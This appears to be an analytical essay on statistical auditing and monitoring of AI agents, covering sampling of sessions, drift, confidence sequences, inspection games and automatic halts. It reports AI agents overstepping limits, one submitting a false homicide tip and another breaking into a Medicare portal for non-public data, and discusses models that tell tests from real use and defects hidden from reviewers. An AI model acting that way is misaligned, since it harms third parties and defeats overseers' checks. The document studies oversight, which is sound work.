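The sensible unit to review is usually the one at which harm happens. For a leaked password that is a single action, and for a botched customer complaint it is the whole conversation. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined 107 agent sessions using several kinds of evidence, such as whether users had to repeat a request and whether the agent followed its operator's rules. At least one kind of evidence raised a flag in 55 sessions. The record of what the agent had executed raised a flag in only six of those, so someone who reviewed only that record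 would have seen nothing wrong in the other 49. Some flags from the other kinds of evidence may have been false alarms, since simple rules produced many of them.

Reviewing whole sessions takes longer, so the company can check fewer of them. The company also needs to know where a session ends, which is unclear for an agent that runs for weeks. Some defects exist only across several sessions.

### Errors that come together

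An agent that misunderstands a request at its third step will probably act on the misunderstanding in the next 97 steps. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* found that users repeated the request in their next message 51.5 per cent of the time after the agent failed, compared with 12.6 per cent after it succeeded.

As with pull requests read in sequence, this clustering matters if reviewers read neighbouring actions together. They may do so because they often can't judge an action without reading what came before it. If they choose 30 sessions at random and read all 100 actions in each, they make 3,000 checks, but these provide far less information than 3,000 independent checks would.

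Survey statisticians have a correction for this, the *design effect*. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Kish's work in 1965 on surveys that sample people in groups. If reviewers read m items from each cluster, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ, the *intraclass correlation*, is the share of all the variation in quality that lies between clusters. It is 0 if actions in the same session are no more alike than any others, and 1 if every session is entirely good or entirely bad. Dividing the number of checks by the design effect gives the number of independent checks they are worth. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect for sessions of 100 actions is 20.8, and the 3,000 checks are worth 144.

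| Sessions sampled | Actions read in each | Design effect | Independent checks they are worth | Rough bound if all are clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 20.8 | 144 | 2.1% |
| 300 | 10 | 2.8 | 1,071 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.1% |

Longer sessions would barely help, because thirty sessions with a ρ of 0.2 can never give more information than 150 independent checks, however many actions reviewers read in each. Reading a little of many sessions is better, although reviewers then spend more time finding out what each one was about.

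The last column is only a rough guide, because the formula describes how much an average varies and wasn't derived for samples without failures. A company also can't estimate ρ from a clean sample, because the sample contains no variation. If it doesn't want to guess ρ, it can treat each session as one item. If it then reads thirty sessions in full and finds no failures, it can rule out only that more than 9.5 per cent of sessions have failures.

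Measured values of ρ vary widely. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tested 30 models on questions about industrial maintenance, with about 45 variations on each underlying rule. Models tended to get all the variations on a rule right or all of them wrong, so the average ρ was about 0.9. Thousands of questions were therefore worth only about 130 independent ones, and the margin of error grew from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared pairs of models on a general-knowledge test, grouping the questions by school subject, and found a median ρ of just 0.001. But with about 859 questions per subject, even this small correlation nearly doubled the number of questions needed, and for one pair of models the design effect was 31.5. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that allowing for correlation within prompts made almost no difference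 in a large collection of human votes on chatbot answers.

These are all tests or votes, and an agent's sessions at work may be more or less correlated than any of them. The 0.2 in the table is an assumption.

Repeating a test on the same item also adds little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models judge each answer ten times, and the ten judgements provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A model can also repeat the same errors across all of its sessions. A thousand sessions may be plenty for drawing conclusions about that model, but conclusions about its successor have to treat each model version as one cluster, so a company that has reviewed three versions has a sample of three.

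### Audit results go out of date

A bound describes the period that reviewers sampled. Suppose a company has shown that at most 1 per cent of its agents' pull requests are defective, and suppose the defect rate can rise by at most δ a day. After t days without further checks, the bound is

old bound + δt

If δ is 0.05 percentage points, the 1 per cent bound becomes 2 per cent after 20 days. If the company can't tolerate more than 2 per cent, it can rely on the audit result for only those 20 days.

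Drift also limits what a long audit can achieve. At 30 careful checks a day, the company can pool more days to get a larger sample, but the average check is then older. The table assumes that reviewers would notice any defect but find none, that they give their verdicts on the same day, and that δ is still 0.05 points.

| Days of checks pooled | Clean checks | Bound from sampling | Allowance for drift | Bound for today |
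|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 600 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 40 | 1,200 | 0.25% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 3,000 | 0.1% | 2.5% | 2.6% |

Without drift, the company could rule out a rate of 0.1 per cent after five months of checking. With this much drift, it can't get its bound much below 1 per cent, however long it waits. To halve that floor, it would need to check four times as many pull requests a day. Review capacity therefore matters even for estimating a rate, because the company has to gather enough evidence before the earlier results go out of date.

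But nobody knows δ, and *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proves that it can't be determined from outputs nobody has checked. Two companies could have identical records: the same past audits, and pull requests today that are the same length, pass the same tests and get the same scores from an automated monitor. Yet today's unchecked changes could all be sound at one company and all defective at the other. Any rule that uses only these records has to give both companies the same answer, so it can't guarantee anything about today without some limit on how fast unseen quality can change.

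Monitoring is still useful. If an automated score has tracked the defect rate for years, a sudden fall in the score is a good reason to investigate. But a steady score shows that the defect rate is steady only if the relationship between the two hasn't changed, and the company can check that only by reviewing more output.

### A test on fraud decisions

Deng's subject is payment fraud. A model scores each transaction, and a bank wants to approve low scores automatically, block high ones and send the rest to analysts. Analysts also audit a random share of the automated decisions, but they learn the truth only after a delay. In Deng's method, the bank automates a range of scores only if

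bound from audits + (drift allowance × average age of the audits) ≤ the error rate it will tolerate

The bank must set the drift allowance before it sees the audit results.

Deng tested this on three public collections of transactions whose true labels were already known: online purchases, two days of European card payments, and bitcoin transfers. Deng hid the labels, then revealed a random share of them after a simulated delay. With no allowance for drift, the method automated 84 per cent of decisions on the online purchases, 67 per cent on the card payments and 81 per cent on the bitcoin transfers.

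For the online purchases, the error limit for automatic approval was 2 per cent. Adding an allowance of 0.01 percentage points for each day since an audit reduced automation from 84 to 71 per cent. An allowance of 0.05 points a day reduced it to 5 per cent, and 0.1 points a day stopped it. On the first day of the test, 6,643 audits of one range of scores had found 85 errors, which gave an upper bound of 1.906 per cent on the error rate. This met the limit, but the audits were on average 15 days old, so an allowance of just 0.007 points a day would have disqualified that range.

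More auditing didn't always reduce the analysts' work. When they audited 5 per cent of the online purchases, they had to review 27 per cent of all transactions, including those the method wouldn't automate. Auditing 10 per cent cut the total to 23 per cent, because better evidence allowed more automation. Auditing 30 per cent raised it to 38 per cent, because the audits then made up most of the work.

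Underestimating the drift allowance is dangerous. Deng simulated cases where the true error rate was slightly above the limit. With the correct allowance, the method wrongly approved automation at most about 4 per cent of the time. With half the correct allowance, it did so up to 61 per cent of the time. An allowance 50 per cent too high almost eliminated wrong approvals, but cut the rate of correct approvals from 30 per cent to about 1 per cent. Deng tried to estimate the allowance from past data, but the audits were too sparse.

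Assuming no drift worked fairly well in practice. Average error among automatically approved transactions stayed below the limit in all three collections, though only just for bitcoin, where the method exceeded a limit in about a fifth of the periods. Deng also tested the method on synthetic bank-account applications. A large drift allowance barely changed anything there, because the evidence was recent and well within the limit, although Deng had expected it to stop automation there too. So there is no single drift allowance at which every company should stop automating.

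No real analysts took part, and Deng simulated both the audits and the delays, so the study doesn't show how a bank's staff would cope. Fraud is also an easier case than general-purpose AI in some ways. Banks eventually learn about much of it from customers, and Deng kept the scoring model fixed. When a developer replaces the model behind an agent, the defect rate can jump overnight, and a gradual allowance may be far too small. It is safer to discard the old bound on that day and start a new sample. (An agent that deliberately changes its behaviour is harder still.)

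A company can also work backwards to find how quickly its defect rate could have risen before its evidence stopped being valid. If its upper bound on the defect rate is 1 per cent, its limit is 2 per cent and its checks are on average ten days old, the evidence holds unless the rate has been rising by more than 0.1 percentage points a day. This makes the assumption explicit, though managers still have to judge whether it is plausible.

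### Watching the results as they arrive

If earlier results stop applying as the outputs change, reviewers have to keep checking, and managers will want to look at the results as they come in. An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval isn't valid for repeated looks, because it holds for one sample size chosen in advance. A manager who looks after 100, 500 and 1,000 checks and stops at the best result makes the same mistake as a team that draws a new sample because the first one failed.

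A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one calculated after each check, with at least a 95 per cent chance that every one of them contains the true value. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) describes this as the key difference from ordinary intervals, which offer the same chance only for each interval separately. The manager can therefore look at the results at any time and stop checking for any reason.

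One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler. Suppose someone claims that at least 1 per cent of pull requests are defective. The gambler starts with $1 and bets half of their money on each randomly chosen pull request being sound, at odds that would be fair if exactly 1 per cent were defective. A sound one increases the gambler's money by about 0.5 per cent, and a defective one halves it. If the claim is true, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. So if the gambler reaches $20, the company has good grounds to reject the claim, whenever that happens.

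This takes 595 checks if there are no defects, and each defect adds about 138 more. A bolder gambler who stakes everything each time needs only 299 clean checks, the same number as in the fixed plan, but loses everything at the first defect. To build the whole sequence, the company runs such bets against every possible defect rate and keeps the rates that no gambler has yet beaten.

Being free to look at the results at any time usually widens the margin of error. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple method that divides the permitted 5 per cent chance of error among all future looks, with later looks getting smaller shares. After 1,000 checks, its margin is about 9.5 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for the same kind of interval with a sample size fixed in advance. More refined methods widen the margin less.

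Confidence sequences also allow *adaptive auditing*, in which reviewers change what they check as they learn. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) uses a cheap model to score everything and past results to choose which items people should audit. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) have several language models judge every item, then send people mainly the items whose human verdict is hardest to predict. Like Lin and colleagues, they weight the results to correct for the uneven selection. Their method needed about 870 human labels to estimate, to within about five percentage points, how often an AI judge agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers. The best competing method needed about 1,100.

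In the simulations, the guarantee held even when all the AI judges shared the same bias. But efficiency depended heavily on which items people reviewed. Sending them the items on which the AI judges disagreed most was markedly less efficient than choosing items at random.

These savings depend on conditions staying much the same. Gao and colleagues assume that every item comes from one fixed distribution, and leave changes over time to future work. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies similar methods while an agent is still working, so that a company can stop runs that are likely to fail. It sets the alarm using a few hundred earlier runs, and future runs have to resemble those. The guarantee limits how often the alarm stops a run that would have succeeded, not how many failures it misses. On one set of questions, the alarm caught 78 per cent of failing runs and wrongly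 stopped 31 per cent of successful ones.

*Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) allows the error rate to change, but its confidence sequence covers the average rate so far. An agent with a defect rate of 0.1 per cent over its first 9,000 outputs and 5 per cent over the next 1,000 still has an average rate of only 0.59 per cent.

| Method | What it measures | What has to stay the same |
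|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Errors in a finished set of records | The set of records |
| Gao and colleagues | The average human verdict on a stream of items | The mix of items and how people judge them |
| Sadhuka and colleagues | Whether an agent's current run will fail | How successful runs score |
| *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* | The average error rate so far | Nothing, but the current rate may be much higher |
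| Deng | The current error rate | The rate may change only within the drift allowance |

Gamblers can also look for drift. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), a gambler bets against the claim that nothing has changed, and enough winnings set off an alarm. This takes time, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong. Suppose the software company's defect rate jumps from 1 to 3 per cent and its gambler starts betting on exactly that change the same day. The gambler needs at least 228 checks on average to reach $20, which takes nearly eight working days at 30 checks a day. By then the agents have submitted about 45 defective pull requests.

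### What an audit record can't show

Even a perfect analysis of past records may not settle whether a change to an agent is safe. In *Post-Audit Mirage*, Behera and Payal (2026) give the example of an agent that proposes a new rule for who may use a system. The rule passes every test on stored requests and may stay safe, but if different people start using a sensitive part of the system, it harms a small group of them.

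If the record is the same in both futures, any rule for deciding from that record has the same chances in both of leading to approval of the change (p), refusal (q) or no decision (r). Its error rate is p in the harmful future and q in the safe one. Since p and q add up to 1 − r, at least one of them must be (1 − r)/2 or more. For example, a rule that leads to no decision 20 per cent of the time is wrong at least 40 per cent of the time in one of the two futures.

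Behera and Payal built 272 such pairs of simulated futures, and nine decision rules failed to distinguish the futures in each pair. The rules had to fail because the records were made identical, and the exercise doesn't show how often real audits face the same problem. Their more practical result concerns monitoring the agent once it is running and people report which outcomes were harmful. With up to 20,000 new observations per future, their monitor reliably identified the safe and the harmful future in every pair.

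The monitor did less well on harder problems, where the affected group was rarer, its harm rate was closer to the limit or half the outcomes were hidden. Only four of 18 combinations led to reliable decisions within 20,000 observations. A group that makes up 2 per cent of users supplies only about 400 of those observations. In such cases the monitor tends to remain undecided, which is better than approving the change. But it assumes that the harm rate within each group is stable and that the list of groups is complete. Its evidence also comes from letting people use a system that may be harming them.

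Testers can gather some of the missing evidence before release. In *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, Li, Bi and Ding (2026) use the term "audit blind spots" for situations that a new agent will often meet but that seldom appear in its predecessor's logs. Collecting more of the old agent's logs won't help if it never entered a situation. Li and colleagues calculate which extra trials would best fill the gaps, update the plan after each round, and combine the results with the old logs. This gave more accurate estimates of performance in two simulated environments and in a driving study based on Waymo's records.

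The method works only if the surroundings respond to an action in the same way in the old logs, the trials and actual use. That is a reasonable assumption for a car, since a wet road is equally slippery whichever software is driving. It is less reasonable for an office agent, because people who get a more capable one will probably start giving it harder work.

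## Does random checking work on a system that reacts to it?

People often behave better when they expect a check, whereas the chance of an inspection doesn't make a road less slippery. A ticket inspector who checks a random 5 per cent of a train's passengers learns roughly how many haven't paid and gives the others a reason to pay. Spot checks can therefore both measure and deter, although a secret audit only measures and a dummy camera only deters.

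The sampling calculations so far have been about measurement. But according to *Timely inspection and deterrence*, people who verify compliance with formal agreements usually see deterrence as their main purpose.

### When breaking the rules doesn't pay

Suppose someone who breaks a rule gains g if nobody notices and loses b if caught, while complying brings neither gain nor loss. If the chance of being caught is c, breaking the rule brings on average

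(1 − c)g − cb

This is zero or less, so that breaking the rule doesn't pay, when

c ≥ g / (g + b)

If a train ticket costs $3 and the fine is $60, a passenger without a ticket saves $3 if nobody checks and loses $57 if somebody does. The fine is 20 times the fare, so checking one passenger in 20 is enough, at least for passengers who know the odds and weigh them this way.

Game theorists call this kind of problem an *inspection game*. Kolokoltsov and Yang (2015), in *Inspection games in a mean field setting*, trace the idea to Dresher and Kuhn in the early 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union needed ways to monitor arms control agreements. Economists later applied it to tax inspection. Kolokoltsov and Yang give the simplest version as a table, in which the first number is the payoff to the person under inspection and the second is the inspector's:

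| | Inspector checks | Inspector doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Person breaks the rule | −1, 1 | 2, −2 |
| Person complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Here g is 2 and b is 1, so the inspector has to check at least two-thirds of the time. But if everyone complies, the inspector loses a point on each check, finds nothing, and is tempted to stop. Once the checks stop, the other person again gains by breaking the rule. In the only stable outcome, both sides act unpredictably, with the inspector checking two-thirds of the time and the other person breaking the rule a quarter of the time.

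An inspector can do better by making a binding public commitment to a rate of inspection. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) considers an inspector who does this and decides at random whether to inspect each case. At the threshold rate, the other person complies because they no longer gain by breaking the rule. Committing suits inspectors who prefer compliance to catching someone. In Kolokoltsov and Yang's table, the inspector earns a point for every catch and would do slightly worse by committing.

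Suppose engineers at the software company are required to test the agents' code before submitting it, and some are tempted to skip this. The chance of catching any one untested pull request is the share of pull requests that reviewers read, multiplied by the chance that they notice when one they read is untested. The table assumes that the five reviewers still read 30 pull requests a day and notice 60 per cent of the untested ones they read.

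| Pull requests a day | Share read | Chance of catching a given violation | Loss needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 60% | 0.7 times the gain |
| 200 | 15% | 9% | 10 times the gain |
| 2,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 110 times the gain |
| 20,000 | 0.15% | 0.09% | 1,110 times the gain |

Higher volume weakens deterrence much more than it weakens measurement. Thirty random checks a day give the same information about the defect rate whether the agents submit 2,000 pull requests or 20,000, but an engineer who skips the tests once is a tenth as likely to be caught at the higher volume. The company could make up for this by raising the penalty, but it can't do much more to an engineer than dismiss them.

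Random checks are more likely to catch repeat offenders, so they can discourage a habit even when they are too rare to discourage a single lapse. At 2,000 pull requests a day, an engineer who skips the tests 100 times has about a 60 per cent chance of being caught at least once.

### Checks that people can predict

All of this assumes that nobody knows which items the reviewers will check. The best evidence of what happens when people do know comes from air pollution monitoring. To save money, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites measure airborne particles only one day in six, on dates it publishes a year ahead. The schedule would give a reasonable sample if nobody reacted to it, because a six-day cycle falls on every day of the week in turn.

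*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used 13 years of satellite data to compare the air on monitored and unmonitored days around sites that measured pollution one day in six. Particulate pollution was 1.6 per cent lower on monitored days. Sites that measured every day showed no such gap, and the gap disappeared when a one-day-in-six monitor closed. Cities were also 10 per cent more likely to issue air-quality warnings, which ask residents to pollute less, on monitored days.

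The overall error was 1.6 per cent, but it was close to zero where the air had recently been good and more than 7 per cent where a county was approaching the legal limit. The measurements were therefore least accurate where they were most likely to affect a decision.

*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a similar problem for firms that must report regularly on their AI systems. A simulated firm files 12 reports, one every six months, and an auditor checks four of them, chosen at random. When the firm learns in advance which four, it reports honestly in those and overstates its results by five percentage points in the other eight, so the auditor never catches it. Adding audits after a suspicious result doesn't help, because the announced audits never produce one.

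When the auditor doesn't reveal which four of the 12 reports it will check, a firm that overstates every report gets caught in all 30 runs. A firm that tries to guess those four and is honest only in the ones it guesses also gets caught in all 30, as expected, because only one of the 495 possible guesses is right.

The benchmark has no gains or penalties, and a firm that gets caught carries on as before. The auditor also knows the true figure whenever it checks. Burnat and Davidson say their results don't show how real firms behave. The results do show that choosing dates at random achieves little if the firm then learns the dates. Zou's results are better evidence that some organisations would take advantage of knowing the dates.

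A known limit on the number of checks can be as bad as a known inspection date. In von Stengel's model, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections, and the other side can count them. If the inspector has committed to a random schedule, the other side complies while any inspections remain, then breaks the rules at every opportunity. A software company would have the same problem if its reviewers visibly finished their 30 checks by lunchtime, because the AI could then break the rules all afternoon without being checked.

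### Choosing after the work is done

The company can avoid this by drawing the sample only after the work is finished and recorded. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a customer who pays a cloud provider to train a model further but isn't allowed to see the model. The provider might save money by skipping some of the training.

Jin and colleagues divide the training into blocks. As it works, the provider sends the customer a cryptographic fingerprint of the state of the computation at the start and end of each block. The customer later picks some blocks at random, and a protected part of the provider's hardware repeats those calculations and compares the results. Because the customer already has the fingerprints, the provider can't repair a bad block once it learns which ones the customer has picked. In tests on two language models, keeping these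 records increased training time by 11 to 36 per cent.

If the provider has altered 100 out of 1,000 blocks and the customer checks only ten, the customer has about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one altered block (1 − 0.9^10). If the provider has altered only one block, the chance falls to 1 per cent, and the customer can deter this only if the provider would lose at least 99 times what it gains if caught. Jin and colleagues think the loss would be large, because a single detection would permanently destroy the customer's trust. They also point out that random checks encourage a cheating provider to alter as few blocks as possible, so the protection depends on how many blocks the provider must alter for a given kind of cheating.

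Repeating a calculation reveals almost any substantial change, so the probability of detection is close to one. Human reviewers of code or contracts can't detect problems that reliably, but they can follow the same order of events. The agents submit their work, the company stores a record that nobody can alter, and a computer chooses what to review only after that. The company can announce the rate of checking, because the rate is what deters people, as long as it keeps the selection secret until the agents have submitted their work.

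It is safest to start checking only after the provider has delivered all the work. Jin and colleagues warn that if the customer starts earlier, the provider may learn from the first checks how often and where the customer looks.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Random sampling also fails if the product behaves differently during the check. Volkswagen, for example, sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that detected the standard laboratory emissions test. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where the vehicles emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

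The laboratory test had zero probability of detecting this defect, so regulators could have tested every one of those vehicles there and found nothing wrong. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem in 2014 by measuring emissions on the road. Even then, Volkswagen employees gave regulators innocent explanations for more than 18 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The EPA has since added screening for such software, and its settlement requires Volkswagen to test vehicles in use with the same type of portable equipment that exposed the defect.

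The case also shows how hard it is to deter people who expect to get away with something. The $4.3 billion in penalties and $15.7 billion in settlements came to about $34,000 per vehicle. Suppose the company gained $3,000 from each one (an invented figure). If its managers had foreseen those costs, a roughly 8 per cent chance of being caught should have deterred them. Perhaps they thought the chance was lower, or expected a much smaller penalty.

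They may also not have been thinking about the company's money at all. Penalties on a company deter its staff only if the staff care about the company's losses or face some of their own. American prosecutors charged six Volkswagen executives and employees in 2017. In May 2025, nearly ten years after the scandal broke, a German court convicted four former managers of fraud and sent two of them to prison, one for four and a half years and the other for two years and seven months (Euronews, 2025).

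### Who is deterred when the producer is a model?

Penalties could not deter Volkswagen's software, but they fell on the company and the people who ran it. Penalties for an AI agent's mistakes can likewise fall on the developer, the company that uses the agent or the engineer who approved its work. Random checks can therefore still deter people from carelessness. For example, under the audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose, researchers may have to explain their AI-assisted work to an outsider, which gives them a reason to understand it first.

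It is less clear what it would mean to deter the agent. The deterrence condition applies only to a person or system that weighs a gain against a possible loss, and most defects aren't violations of the kind an inspection game describes. An agent that misreads a refund request, for example, gains nothing from the mistake, so no penalty could make the mistake less attractive.

A developer can retrain a model, restrict what it may do or withdraw it. It is unsettled whether the prospect of any of these affects what a model does beforehand, as the prospect of prison affects a manager. Retraining after a failure may well improve later output, but it does so by correcting the model, and would work even if the model had never anticipated it.

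A model can also learn to react to checking without deliberating about it. If the developer trains it on reviewers' verdicts, it will probably produce fewer defects of the kinds that reviewers notice, but not necessarily fewer of the kinds they miss. The remaining defects would be harder to find, so a fall in recorded defects would exaggerate the improvement. The company would need to re-estimate its detection probability after each round of training.

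According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on advanced AI, models can sometimes tell tests from real use. Good test results before release may therefore be poor evidence of how a model behaves afterwards, much as Volkswagen's laboratory results were poor evidence of its cars' emissions on the road.

Random checks of real work are less vulnerable to this. If a computer selects the items after the agent has finished, the agent can't tell while working which items will be reviewed. It therefore can't treat those items differently, so a sample from a complete record still measures the output fairly, whether or not the agent reacts to the possibility of a check. An assessor can rely on the sample as evidence about completed work, but has much less reason to assume that the threat of a check makes the agent more careful.

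## What does speed change, apart from volume?

A random sample drawn after an agent has finished is fair evidence about its work, but by then the work has taken effect. Even if a company had enough reviewers to judge every action correctly a minute after the agent completed it, the review would still come too late to stop the action from taking effect.

How many harmful actions build up depends on how fast the agent works and how long it takes to stop it. If the agent takes r actions a minute, a share h of them are harmful, and T minutes pass before someone notices and halts the system, then

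harmful actions before the stop = r × h × T

An agent that takes 1,000 actions a minute, of which 0.1 per cent are harmful, takes one harmful action a minute. It will have taken 120 harmful actions if staff halt it after two hours, and 7,200 if they don't find out for five days.

The same formula gives the time available to stop an agent. A company that can tolerate ten harmful actions has ten minutes to stop this one. If the agent becomes ten times as fast and no more accurate, the company has one minute. If it becomes 100 times as fast, the company has six seconds, which is too short for anyone to read the log and decide what to do.

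Extra reviewers shorten T, up to a point. Suppose reviewers check random actions at one a minute each and notice 60 per cent of the harmful ones they see. They need about 1,667 checks on average to catch the first harmful one, which takes one reviewer nearly 28 hours, 14 reviewers two hours and 100 reviewers 17 minutes. But extra reviewers don't shorten the time it then takes someone to decide that the problem is serious enough to halt the system, and to halt it.

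### Approval before the action or review afterwards

If a person has to approve each action before it happens, T is zero for every harmful action the person catches, but the agent works at human pace. An approver who needs 30 seconds per action can handle two a minute, so 1,000 actions a minute would need 500 approvers. Even 500 wouldn't fully restore the agent's speed, because many of its steps depend on earlier ones. A task with 100 steps in a row would wait 50 minutes for approvals, however many approvers were on duty. The approvers would also develop approval fatigue.

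Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards doesn't slow the agent down, but it suits only harm that someone can undo. Some harm can be undone only for a while. For example, a wrong price is easy to correct in the first minute and much harder once 5,000 people have ordered at that price.

The company can combine the two by letting the agent keep working but delaying when its actions take effect. For example, the agent could approve refunds at noon and the bank could send them at six, which gives reviewers six hours to cancel the bad ones. This doesn't work when the agent's next step depends on the result of a delayed action. The company also has to decide what happens to refunds that nobody has checked by six. If they go out anyway, the delay gives little protection on busy days, when reviewers can't check them all in time.

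Another compromise is to require approval only for actions that can't be undone. If these are 1 per cent of the total, the company needs five approvers at a time instead of 500. But it has to recognise these actions first, which isn't always possible from the command alone.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Even a fairly simple program can cause losses that grow quickly while competent people look for the fault. This happened long before AI agents at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million because of a fault that ran for about 45 minutes. The details come from the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets.

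Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 engineers moved the counter that stopped this function when an order was complete, and didn't retest the function. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old function. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with this setting set off the old function on the eighth server. Without its counter, the function kept buying and selling shares after the customers' orders were complete.

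The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or nearly 90,000 a minute. The eventual loss was about $10 million a minute. A person without special expertise could have seen that a completed order should not produce more trades.

Senior staff realized something was wrong when the market opened, because they saw a large position building up in one account. But their monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when volume was high. It didn't display the account's limit either, so staff had to know it already. Knight also had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned. Its technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading, and at one point removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made those servers run the old function too.

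Much of the 45 minutes therefore seems to have passed after people noticed the problem. T in the formula includes the time they spend working out what is wrong, unless they are allowed to halt the system before investigating.

Knight had also missed an earlier chance to catch the problem. Between about 8:01 and the market opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified an error in the old function. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the loss. Human review would have been fast enough if it had happened before the router started trading.

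The SEC already had a rule that covered this. Its *market access rule*, adopted in November 2010, had required brokers since 2011 to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. Knight's compliance department had decided that the firm's controls met the rule, after an assessment that mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. The department hadn't considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. This was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule, according to the law firm WilmerHale. Knight settled for $12 million and had to hire an independent consultant, whose review would cover the automatic link between the firm's financial limits and its orders.

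### Automatic halts

When a firm's limit is linked to the system that sends its orders, a computer blocks further orders once the firm reaches the limit, and nobody has to diagnose the fault first. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the router, and the firm ended up with positions worth billions. Knight did have automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies.

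AI developers have begun to use automatic halts for agents. Anthropic describes one in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A classifier (a model that sorts actions into categories) checks for attempts to break out of a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The person can then take an hour to investigate without the agent doing any more damage.

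Suppose a monitor catches each harmful action with probability d and halts the agent at the first one it catches. On average

(1 − d) / d

harmful actions get through before the halt. If d is 89 per cent, the rate at which auto mode blocked dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, the average is about 0.12. Even if d is only 10 per cent, the average is nine, far below the 120 that get through in two hours. But this assumes that the monitor has the same chance of catching every harmful action. If the agent is doing a kind of harm that the monitor never recognises, the monitor won't halt it at all.

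False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. At 1,000 actions a minute, a monitor that flags one harmless action in 10,000 halts the agent every ten minutes. Staff who have to restart it six times an hour will probably stop investigating why it halted. Halting can also do damage, for instance when an agent is halfway through moving customer records from one database to another.

A safeguard's speed helps only if the safeguard is running, because a filter can't block anything in conversations that don't pass through it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, in the use of filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

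### Two incidents in 2026

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then performing them. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of the cases (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*).

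Anthropic told the police about the false tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip. Two days later, the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended action. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. The police said such cases involve real victims and grieving families, according to the headline of the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

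The exposure formula counts this as one harmful action, whether Anthropic noticed after a minute or after 81 days. Halting the model immediately would not have withdrawn the tip, but someone could have phoned the detectives right away and told them to ignore it. After 81 days, they might already have spent time on it. When harm can still be corrected, how soon the people affected find out matters as well as how soon the system stops.

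The second incident involved an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from one government health agency. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in parliament:

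| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
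| 19 September | The prime minister's office has heard about the breach | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach while looking back over billions of test and training runs, so volume was probably one reason for the first 54 days of delay. Volume doesn't explain the next 29 days, when OpenAI knew about the breach but hadn't told the agency. Its email then sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day.

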